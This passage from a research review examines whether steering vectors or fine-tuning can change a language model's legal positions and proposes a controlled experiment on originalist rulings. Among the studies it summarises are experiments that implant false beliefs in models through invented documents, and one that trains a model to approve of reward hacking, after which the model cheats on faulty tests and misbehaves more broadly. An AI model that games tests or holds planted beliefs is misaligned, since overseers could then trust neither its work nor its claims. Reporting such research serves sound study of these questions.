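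Steering along these directions also changed the trade-offs. Che and Wu held the activations of Qwen2.5-7B at a high or a low level along each direction and compared the replies. The difference between the two values' scores, which can range from −100 to 100, changed by 42.8 points on average. Random directions changed it by an average of 3.2 points, although some had large effects.

The shared direction worked best for conflicts involving helpfulness or autonomy, and less well for conflicts between two protective values, such as fairness and privacy. It may mostly represent whether to go along with the user. Che and Wu do not claim to have found the mechanism the model normally uses.

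A legal version would have another difficulty, because judges don't rank text, precedent and purpose the same way in every case. Many follow precedent more strictly when it interprets a statute, since the legislature can amend the statute if it disagrees. A model that reasoned as they do would not give precedent one fixed rank.

### How deeply can a model believe something?

Researchers have developed more thorough tests for beliefs about facts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B. The claims ranged from plausible news to an inverse-cube law of gravity, and one was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

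They compared three methods. The first was a persuasive system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. The second was AlphaEdit, which, like ROME, rewrites selected weights. The third was fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents, such as textbooks and news articles, that presented the claim as true.

They tested whether the model used the claim in other tasks, whether it kept asserting the claim under pressure, and whether its activations represented the claim as true. The table gives examples and shows which tests would probably still work on a question with no agreed answer.

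| Test | Example for the cake claim | Use on a contested legal question |
|---|---|---|
| Practical task | Write code for a smart oven | Works: draft a statute or a jury instruction |
| Indirect consequences | Describe safety rules for a bakery | Works: say which older rulings are now in doubt |
| Rough estimate | Estimate a bakery's maintenance budget | Works with care: estimate what share of past privacy rulings were wrong |
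| Warning about false training | Answer from first principles | Partly works: the model has no agreed answer to return to |
| Finding errors | Say what is false in a text that assumes 450°F | Fails: neither side of the dispute is an error |
| Debate | Defend the claim over four turns | Partly works: giving way to a good argument may be reasonable |
| Truth probe | Check whether the claim's activations resemble those of true statements | Fails: there are no agreed labels |

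The prompted model used the false claims in practical tasks and indirect reasoning, much as the fine-tuned one did, but often abandoned them when challenged. AlphaEdit performed poorly throughout. Fine-tuned models usually kept the claims, even when the researchers told them that their training had included something false, but they held the most absurd claims less firmly. One fine-tuned model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that relied on it.

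The prompted model is the most instructive case for legal steering. The prompt produced a change that reached unseen cases and appeared in tasks that never mentioned it, which are two of the signs above, but it did not give the model a belief it would stand by. A steering vector might do the same, but Slocum and colleagues did not test one. They also list normative beliefs as an open question.

Slocum and colleagues also found that an ordinary truth probe classified many of the prompted claims as true, even though the model gave them up under pressure. A stricter probe relied partly on features related to how normal or conventional a text was. A high reading for a statement such as "the Constitution's meaning is fixed" might therefore mean only that the model treats the statement as orthodox.

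Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, applied similar tests to a belief about what is acceptable, which is closer to a legal view. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in a test to score well without doing the task) as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. Afterwards, the model expressed approval of reward hacking more often in answers to direct questions, in related tasks and in debates, so by these measures it had adopted the belief.

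Next, they trained the model on coding problems with faulty tests, where it learned to cheat. Models that learn to cheat like this can start to misbehave in unrelated situations. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented this, so a real belief that cheating was acceptable should have prevented it too. But the models that had read the documents ended up with higher misbehaviour scores (0.37 to 0.55) than models that hadn't (0.25 to 0.36).

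Jose and Stastny suggest that training a model on documents can create a new association but does not easily override an old one. If a model already associates originalism with conservatism, fine-tuning it on documents that present originalism as politically neutral might change what it says about originalism without changing what it learns from later training. A researcher could test this by training the model further on originalist rulings in one area of law, then checking whether its rulings in other areas become more originalist or only more conservative.

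This test would be demanding, and it arguably wouldn't measure belief, since how a model learns may differ from what it currently holds. Fine-tuning on invented documents can also make a model's preferences less coherent, according to findings cited in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which would make a stable legal position harder to achieve.

### Keeping a position through a conversation

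Herbster and colleagues also tested steering over multi-turn conversations. They steered Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty for five turns and towards compassion for ten, and both traits lasted even though the system prompt told the model to be deceptive or dismissive. With the ordinary method, which adds the same vector at every token, the model repeated itself more, and its compassionate replies became less coherent as the conversation went on. Methods that steered only the tokens on the wrong side of a boundary caused less repetition and kept the compassionate replies coherent.

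But the steering was active in every turn, so the traits may have lasted only because it continued. In a stricter legal test, the researcher would turn the steering off after the first ruling and then present a related case. Even then, the model could follow its earlier ruling in the conversation to stay consistent. To check for this, the researcher would need to show the same conversation to an unsteered model and see whether it rules the same way.

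### Holding a view or playing a character

A model that passes all these tests might still be playing the part of an originalist judge instead of applying originalism. This matters because a character comes with traits that don't follow from its views.

In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) showed how easily a model picks up such bundles. They trained two models on documents about invented characters, each with two unrelated traits. A character called Acaciawl, for example, loves owls and acacia trees. After this training, the models showed neither preference. When the researchers then fine-tuned the models to name the owl as their favourite animal, the models also began to name the acacia as their favourite tree. Across three characters, the second trait appeared in 23% to 93% of replies. It never appeared in models that had not been trained on the documents.

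The second trait also emerged when Hahm and colleagues only prompted or steered a model towards the first. When some documents linked trait A to B and others linked B to C, fine-tuning on A brought out C in 64% to 100% of replies, even though no single document mentioned both A and C.

Liking owls does not imply liking acacias, so the models were following an association rather than an argument. A legal vector could spread to unseen cases in the same way. Suppose a model was trained on many profiles of originalist judges who write caustic dissents and favour the police. Steering it towards originalism might then produce caustic prose and rulings for the police, whatever originalism implies about the case. A crossing case such as *Crawford* could expose this, because originalist reasoning favoured the defendant there, while a judge like those in the profiles would side with the prosecution.

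Steering can also push a model deeper into a character than the prompt alone would. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, recorded the activations of three models as they played up to 275 roles and as they answered as themselves. They subtracted the average activations for the roles from those for the default assistant and called the result the Assistant Axis. An unsteered model prompted to play a lawyer typically answered that it was a language model that could give legal advice. Steering the models away from the assistant end of the axis made them more likely to claim another identity. For example, Qwen 3 32B, steered this way and prompted to play an economist, said it was born in São Paulo.

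A vector built by asking a model to write as an originalist judge could also push the model into playing a judge. A simple check is to ask the steered model who it is. If it answers that it is a judge, it is playing a role, and its rulings may change back when a user asks for an ordinary summary. Lu and colleagues found that some conversations cause a similar drift without steering, including ones where the user asks for a particular author's voice. A request to write like Scalia might therefore start the drift by itself.

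A model can have a legal position while playing a character, because the default assistant is itself a character that developers trained the model to play. The number of roles in which the new tendency appears is a more useful test than whether the model is playing a character. If a model leans towards textualism only when the prompt says "You are a judge", its position is narrower than that of a model that also leans that way when tutoring a student or editing a contract.

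### A preference that changes with the character

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model uses the same internal representation of preferences when it plays different characters. They gave Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, including maths problems, ordinary chatbot requests and harmful requests, and recorded which task each model chose. From these choices, they calculated a utility for each task, a number that is higher the more the model favours the task. They then trained a probe to predict the utilities from the model's activations and called the probe's weights a preference vector.

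They call the vector genuine for three reasons. It predicted the utilities of new tasks well (correlations of 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen), it did nearly as well on topics left out of training, and its readings changed when the model's preferences changed but the task did not. For example, adding "You adore cheese" to the prompt raised the readings for tasks about cheese.

The remaining reason is that the vector controlled choices in Gemma. Gilg and colleagues added it to the words of one task and subtracted it from the words of the other, then reversed the signs. This moved the probability of choosing a task from about 1% to about 99%. A random vector of the same size had no effect. Steering had no comparable effect in Qwen.

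The vector seems to track what the character the model is playing favours. When Gemma answered as the default assistant, the vector's readings were higher for replies that fulfilled harmless requests than for those that fulfilled harmful ones. When a prompt gave Gemma an evil character, the order reversed. Readings from a probe trained on a separate text-encoding model did not reverse, so the wording of the conversation is unlikely to explain the whole effect. In Qwen, the evil character narrowed the gap between the two kinds of reply but did not reverse the order.

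The vector also worked on characters it had not been trained on. Although the evil character's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's, the probe trained on the assistant predicted them with a weak positive correlation of 0.24. In Gemma, the same vector steered the choices of all six characters the researchers tried. However, a probe did not transfer at all between the default Qwen and a version fine-tuned to be a sadist.

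If legal judgements work this way, a vector trained on a model's rulings might represent "this side should win" for whichever judge the model is playing. Adding it to the words of one party's brief could then flip the verdicts of both an originalist character and a living constitutionalist one. Gilg and colleagues did something similar when they steered the evil character into choosing harmless tasks. The verdicts would change even on unseen cases, but neither character would read the Constitution any differently. To rule this out, a researcher needs to test cases where the interpretive method being steered toward favours different parties, and to apply the vector without singling out either party's brief.

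### Does a model have a position at all?

A sceptic could accept every test in this section and still deny that the model has a position. On this view, a model only produces text that suits the prompt, and its "position" is a pattern that readers find in the outputs. Gilg and colleagues raise the related worry that the preferences a model displays may belong to the character it is playing and not to the model. They found no clear sign of a single agent with its own preferences behind the characters, although linear probes could have missed one. Coan and Surden easily reversed two models' rulings on abortion, which also gives the sceptic some support.

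Slocum and colleagues avoid the dispute by measuring belief through how the model uses a claim and how its activations represent it. They draw partly on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that it makes sense to attribute beliefs to a system when doing so reliably predicts its behaviour. Defining a legal position as a stable tendency takes the same approach, and does not assume that the model understands or is convinced of anything. A litigant whose case depends on a model's reading of a statute needs to know whether the model would read a similar statute the same way, and a researcher can test that without deciding whether the model has beliefs.

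The sceptic's argument should still affect how researchers describe their results. If a tendency appears only with a particular prompt, character and active steering vector, the position belongs to that combination, and attributing it to the model alone would be misleading. But people who disagree about whether machines have beliefs can still agree on a test. Someone who thinks a steered model has become a textualist and someone who thinks it is only imitating one should both expect it to side with Kagan against the fishing captain more often than before.

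## What would a convincing experiment look like?

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether she can move an open model from living-constitutionalist rulings towards originalist ones without changing the prompt. There is no published experiment to follow, so this design borrows from studies of other behaviours. Its legal cases and results are invented.

### Cases that no court has decided

Models have often memorised the outcomes of famous cases, so the test cases must be new to them. One option is to disguise real decisions, as Blair-Stanek and Van Durme did. They kept only opinions of 10,000 to 50,000 characters, because shorter ones tend to rest on procedural grounds and longer ones are hard to summarise. They estimate that about 13,000 split appeals decisions since 1950 would qualify. But summaries can favour one side, which they offer as one explanation for why their three models agreed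 with one another far more often (on 70% to 79% of answers) than with the courts.

Writing new cases gives the researcher more control. She could invent a state whose constitution, adopted in 1868, guarantees "trial by jury". The state now lets ten of twelve jurors convict, and a defendant convicted that way appeals. The prompt contains the clause, a paragraph on what people in 1868 understood it to mean, and a paragraph on how majority verdicts work today. She then asks the model who should win, without mentioning any interpretive method.

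Each case has two versions that differ only in the history. In one, records from 1868 show that a verdict had to be unanimous, which favours the defendant. In the other, they show that ten votes were enough, which favours the state. An originalist should rule for the defendant in the first version and for the state in the second. A living constitutionalist who gave the history no weight should rule the same way in both.

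The main measure can then be the share of rulings, across both versions, that go to the side the history supports. A consistent originalist would score 100% and the living constitutionalist 50%.

| Effect of steering | Defendant wins when history favours defendant | Defendant wins when history favours state | Share for the side history favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| More originalist | 80% | 30% | 75% |
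| More sympathetic to defendants | 90% | 70% | 60% |

General sympathy for defendants cancels out, and a partisan lean should too, because every pair includes its own crossing case. The model might still give more weight to any paragraph about the past. A third version can test for this by dating the same records to 1930, since an originalist has little reason to care what people thought the clause meant about sixty years after its adoption.

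Two constitutional lawyers, ideally one sympathetic to each method, should check which side each history supports and drop any case they disagree about. The history in the remaining cases will be clearer than in real ones, where it is often disputed. A model that follows a clear record might not read a disputed one as an originalist would, so the researcher should add some disguised real cases as a secondary test.

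### Building, tuning and testing

The researcher needs three sets of material that don't overlap: about 200 pairs of contrasting texts to build the vector, 30 cases to choose the layer and strength, and 60 cases for the test. The test cases should cover areas of law that the texts don't. The texts should contain no instruction to be an originalist, and conservative results should be equally common on both sides of the pairs.

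Two hundred pairs should be enough to build the vector. In the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested 36 behaviours in the now very old Llama 2 7B Chat. For most behaviours, a vector built from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500, so more pairs would barely have changed its direction.

Braun also found a cheap warning sign. If dᵢ is the difference in activations within pair i, and v is the average of these differences, the pairs' directional agreement is the average of

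(dᵢ·v) / (‖dᵢ‖‖v‖).

Behaviours with low agreement tended to respond less to steering, and more of their test examples moved the wrong way. Before steering any cases, the researcher can check whether the originalist pairs point in many different directions. If they do, she has reason to doubt that adding any one vector will work.

She can't safely reuse a steering strength from someone else's experiment. According to *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), the range that works varies substantially with the concept, the prompt and the steering method. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) chose each strength using half of their instructions and measured its effect on the other half. She would use the 30 tuning cases to choose hers.

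*When is Your LLM Steerable?* leaves out items where the unsteered answer already shows the target concept. A researcher who does the same should draw new unsteered rulings for the main comparison. Cases included because of an unusually low score will tend to score higher on the next run even without steering, and reusing the original rulings would count that rise as an effect of steering.

Before running the test, she should publish the measure, the layer, the strength, the number of rulings per case, the statistical test and the smallest average shift she would count as meaningful, perhaps 10 percentage points.

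### How often do rulings change by themselves?

If a model sides with the history 60% of the time, the chance that two rulings on the same case differ is

0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48.

With 60 such cases, a researcher who compared one unsteered ruling with one steered ruling per case would see about 29 changes even if the steering did nothing. Comparing majorities of 21 rulings would still show about 17 changes (29% of cases), because each majority favors the history only 83% of the time.

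It is better to compare shares. With n rulings in each condition, the standard error of the difference between two shares is

√(2p(1 − p)/n),

which is about 0.155 when p is 0.6 and n is 20. Chance alone will therefore often move a single case by 15 points. Averaged over 60 cases, the standard error from sampling falls to 0.155/√60, or about 2 points.

Repeated sampling also makes a real effect easier to detect. Suppose steering raises the share from 60% to 75% in every case. The table shows how many of the 60 cases would move in each direction, on average.

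| Rulings per case in each condition | Towards the history | Away from it | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 9 | 33 |
| 20 | 48 | 7 | 5 |

A split of 18 to 9 is weak evidence, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time. A split of 48 to 7 would almost never occur by chance.

### A paired test

For each case, the researcher collects 20 rulings with steering and 20 without, splitting each set evenly between the two versions of the history. Suppose the share of rulings for the side history favours is higher with steering than without in 34 cases, lower in 14 and the same in 12.

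A sign test drops the 12 unchanged cases and asks how surprising the rest would be if steering had no effect. Each of the 48 cases would then be as likely to rise as to fall, like a coin toss. The probability of 34 or more rises is

[C(48,34) + C(48,35) + … + C(48,48)] / 2⁴⁸ ≈ 0.0028,

where C(48,k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 48. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.0055. A split of 32 to 16 would also have passed the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.029), while 31 to 17 would have narrowly missed it (p = 0.059).

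The test doesn't measure the size of the shifts. Each of the 34 cases could have moved by only one ruling out of 20, so she also has to report the average shift and compare it with the minimum she set. The test is also valid only if the cases are independent. Five wordings of the jury dispute are one case, so she should average their results before counting.

### Ruling out other explanations

A result of 34 to 14 shows that the steering had an effect, but not that it worked through originalism, so each control tests another possible explanation.

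| Control | Rival explanation | Expected result if the model became more originalist |
|---|---|---|
| 19 random directions of equal length | Any push this large changes rulings | The originalist vector has a larger effect than all 19 |
| Vectors for politics, judicial style and siding with defendants | A related concept does the work | Each has a clearly smaller effect |
| The same vector with the opposite sign | Any disturbance moves rulings this way | The share falls towards 50% |
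| Half strength as well as full strength | One setting got lucky | The effect grows with strength |
| Settled legal questions and everyday facts | The vector changes answers in general | These answers stay the same |
| Checks on coherence and legal accuracy | The model is damaged | Errors are no more common than before |
| A prompt to decide as an originalist | The cases can't detect originalism | The share rises sharply |

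*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) is the best example to follow for the first two controls. It studies language models used as judges, which score other models' answers from 1 to 10. The researchers added irrelevant cues to the answers, such as a note that most reviewers had found an answer unhelpful, and computed the direction in which each cue moved the judge's activations. They then added that direction to Llama 3.1 8B's activations while it scored answers without the cue.

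The scores shifted by 0.85 to 3.43 points, depending on the cue. These shifts were 5.9 to 11.1 times as large as those from random directions of the same length added at the same layer, which averaged 0.14 to 0.31 points. The shifts are Wasserstein distances, the smallest average change that would turn one set of scores into the other. The researchers had tuned the strength on separate data and accepted only settings that produced valid scores in at least 93% of outputs.

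They drew five random directions per cue. The gaps were so wide that five were probably enough, but an effect on legal answers may be much smaller. If the originalist vector were no better than a random one, it would still have the largest of the six effects about one time in six. With 19 random directions, that chance falls to one in 20.

The experiment should also directly compare the average shifts produced by the originalist and random vectors. If the originalist vector produced a split of 32 to 16 and a random one produced 31 to 17, only the first would be statistically significant, even though the two results would be nearly identical.

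Random directions are a weak control because, as Xu, Li and colleagues point out, a random direction in thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to whichever direction determines the score. Even a vector that simply meant "give a lower score" would move scores much further. They also tried steering with the vector for a different cue, which moved scores about 40% to 45% as far as the right vector did, and roughly three to four and a half times as far as random directions. A good part of each vector's effect was evidently not specific to its cue. An originalist vector could easily share as much of its effect with a political one, so the design needs both kinds of control.

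Steering can damage the model. In *AxBench*, the model followed instructions less well as the steering strength rose, whichever method Wu and colleagues used. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (2024) recommends running small versions of standard benchmarks and measuring perplexity, which rises as a model assigns lower probabilities to ordinary text. A legal experiment should add its own checks, such as whether the steered model still quotes the clause correctly and still gives 35 as the minimum age for a president.

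The experiment has 27 conditions: one without steering, three with the originalist vector, 19 with random directions, three with related vectors and one with the prompt. In each condition, the model rules 20 times on each of 60 cases, which gives 32,400 short opinions in total.

### Who should score the opinions?

The 32,400 opinions are too many for people to read, so a program would have to record the winner from a fixed final line in each. Having another model judge the reasoning as well could introduce bias. In the biased-judge study, all seven judges that Xu, Li and colleagues tested, including GPT-4.1, gave lower scores on average when an answer came with an unfavourable cue, although its content was the same. The average drops ranged from 0.36 to 0.94 points. Human raters compared answers with and without six of the seven kinds of cue and found no meaningful difference in quality.

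Some of the cues resemble features of a legal opinion that steering might change. When the researchers marked an answer's claims as lacking citations, Llama 3.1 8B lowered the answer's score by 0.79 points on average. Adding a plausible academic reference made almost no difference. A model judge might therefore penalise an opinion for how it cites authority rather than how it reasons.

Model judges can also contradict themselves. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2% of a judge's verdicts on individual prompts changed when the researchers reran it unchanged. They had chosen to compare two almost evenly matched models, which makes reversals more likely, but contested cases are close too. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found lower rates, from about 0.1% to 9.7% depending on the judge.

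A model used as a judge can score consistently and still be wrong. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models rescore 15 Thai bar-exam essay answers at temperature 0. Claude 4.6 Opus's agreement with itself was 0.998, where 1 is perfect, and GPT-5.4 Pro's was 0.877. Agreement among the three models was lower, between 0.76 and 0.82, which repeated runs of a single judge would not have shown.

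Lawyers should therefore read a random sample, perhaps one opinion per case from each of four conditions: no steering, the originalist vector, a random vector and the prompt. That makes 240 opinions. Three lawyers would read each opinion, with the order shuffled and the condition hidden. They would first read it without its final line and say which side the reasoning supports, to catch opinions whose reasoning favors one side and whose ruling favors the other. They would then label the interpretive method and note any legal errors.

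Raters may recognize steered text by its repetition or odd phrasing, so at the end they should guess which opinions came from a steered model. If they guess much better than chance, the blinding has failed and their labels are less reliable. Even if the blinding works, trained readers agree only moderately about legal philosophy, so the ruling should remain the main measure, with the raters' labels as a check on it.

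### How reliable has steering been?

If the vector had a uniform 15-point effect, sampling noise would still make about seven cases move the wrong way, but 14 did. The excess might mean that the true effect is smaller, or that the vector has the opposite effect on certain cases. Sampling new answers for the 14 cases can help to distinguish these explanations. If the wrong-way movement was noise, most of the cases should not repeat it.

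Earlier work gives good reason to expect steering to backfire sometimes. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan et al., 2024) tested 40 datasets on two models that are now very old. Steering usually worked on average, but in many datasets a substantial share of the examples moved in the opposite direction. Part of the cause was a bias towards particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", which persisted even though the training examples were balanced. Vectors also generalised best to prompts where the model already tended to show the behaviour.

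The same behaviours tended to be hard to steer in both models, so part of the difficulty came from the behaviour or its dataset. Braun's results support this, since low directional agreement and poor separation between positive and negative examples along the steering vector both predicted weak effects. Braun suggests that a straight line is too simple to represent some behaviours. Originalism could well be one of them, since it requires a judge to use a dictionary, a debate in Congress and an old precedent in different ways.

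Braun tried to improve reliability by computing vectors from seven kinds of prompt, with different combinations of instructions, worked examples and filled-in answers. The vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well. This is mildly encouraging for building vectors without instructions, but it also means that better prompts are unlikely to help with behaviours that are hard to steer.

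Success in one model may not carry over to another. *Steering off Course* tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families and found that their effectiveness varied substantially from model to model. None of the three simply adds a difference of means, but the researcher would still be wise to repeat her experiment on a second family of models before drawing a general conclusion.

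### How does steering compare with a prompt?

The prompt in the table of controls shows whether the cases can detect originalism, and its effect can be compared with the effect of steering. If one sentence in the prompt shifts the answers by 35 points, a 10-point shift from the vector looks modest.

*AxBench* is the best-known comparison. Wu and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B and 9B towards 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A judge model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read fluently (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean,

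3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

which counts as 0 if any of the three is 0. They separately measured how well most of the methods could detect a concept in a text, using AUC.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
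| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference-of-means vectors and probes were among the best detectors but were much worse than a prompt at steering, so a vector that separates originalist opinions from others almost perfectly may still steer badly.

*AxBench* is a poor guide to legal positions for other reasons too. Its concepts came from automatic descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, which Wu and colleagues admit lean towards individual words. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises the benchmark for using these descriptions instead of explicit definitions of behaviour. The concept score also rewards a reply for including the concept, so a change in wording alone could earn full marks.

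Later work has narrowed the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose and labelled sparse autoencoder features with more supervision and came close to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning. But LoRA averaged only 0.615 in the original comparison, well below prompting. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), prompting stopped improving at Gemma 2 9B, while trained steering vectors kept improving with larger or more capable models. Heyman and Vandeputte's prompt-imitating vectors also compared well with prompting on *AxBench*, though prompting was still stronger for complex instructions.

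As recently as October 2026, *One Token Can Be Enough* described prompting as a strong baseline that often balances control and text quality better than steering does. It also found that steering briefly, sometimes at a single token, often kept much of the effect and did less damage to the model's other abilities. The researcher could include brief steering among the settings she tries on her tuning cases.

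The outcome may depend on what kind of behaviour originalist reasoning is for a model. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared steering with prompting for several kinds of behaviour and scored how strongly the replies showed each one.

| Target | Steering | Prompting Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 |
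| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The study concludes that steering is suited to changing general dispositions but is less effective at adding knowledge or a complex identity. Giving more weight to history is arguably a disposition, but a model needs knowledge to argue like Justice Scalia. A vector might therefore change which side wins without producing a competent originalist opinion, and scoring only the quality of the argument would not detect that change.

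### What each result would allow her to conclude

If the originalist vector passes every control, the researcher can say that steering made the model's rulings follow the original meaning more closely in cases like these. To say that the model's position has changed, she also needs evidence from outside the rulings, such as how the model shortens a brief.

A claim about location also needs ablation and activation patching on the unsteered model, which must have a tendency of its own to explain.

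Even then, she could seldom identify a single direction as responsible. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* proves that many different vectors added at one layer can have indistinguishable effects on the output. In its experiments, vectors kept 95% to 100% of their effect after perpendicular changes. Any claim about location should therefore name a layer or a group of components, unless she has separate evidence for one direction.

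| Pattern of results | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| Steered and unsteered rulings differ no more than two unsteered runs do | Nothing shown |
| Neither the vector nor the prompt changes the share | Nothing shown, because the cases may not detect originalism |
| The prompt raises the share but the vector doesn't | This vector failed at the settings tried, though another might work |
| Random directions do as much as the vector | Disturbing the model changes its rulings |
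| Defendants win more often whatever the history | The model favours one side more, with no change of method |
| Opinions sound more originalist but the share stays the same | Surface shift |
| The share rises, but accuracy on settled law falls | Unclear, because damage may explain the change |
| The share rises on unseen cases and every control holds | Rulings moved towards originalism |
| The same, and the change appears in other tasks and survives counterargument about as well as the model's ordinary positions | Position moved |
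| The same, and removing and patching a site in the unsteered model changes its original tendency, while other sites have much less effect | Position moved and located |
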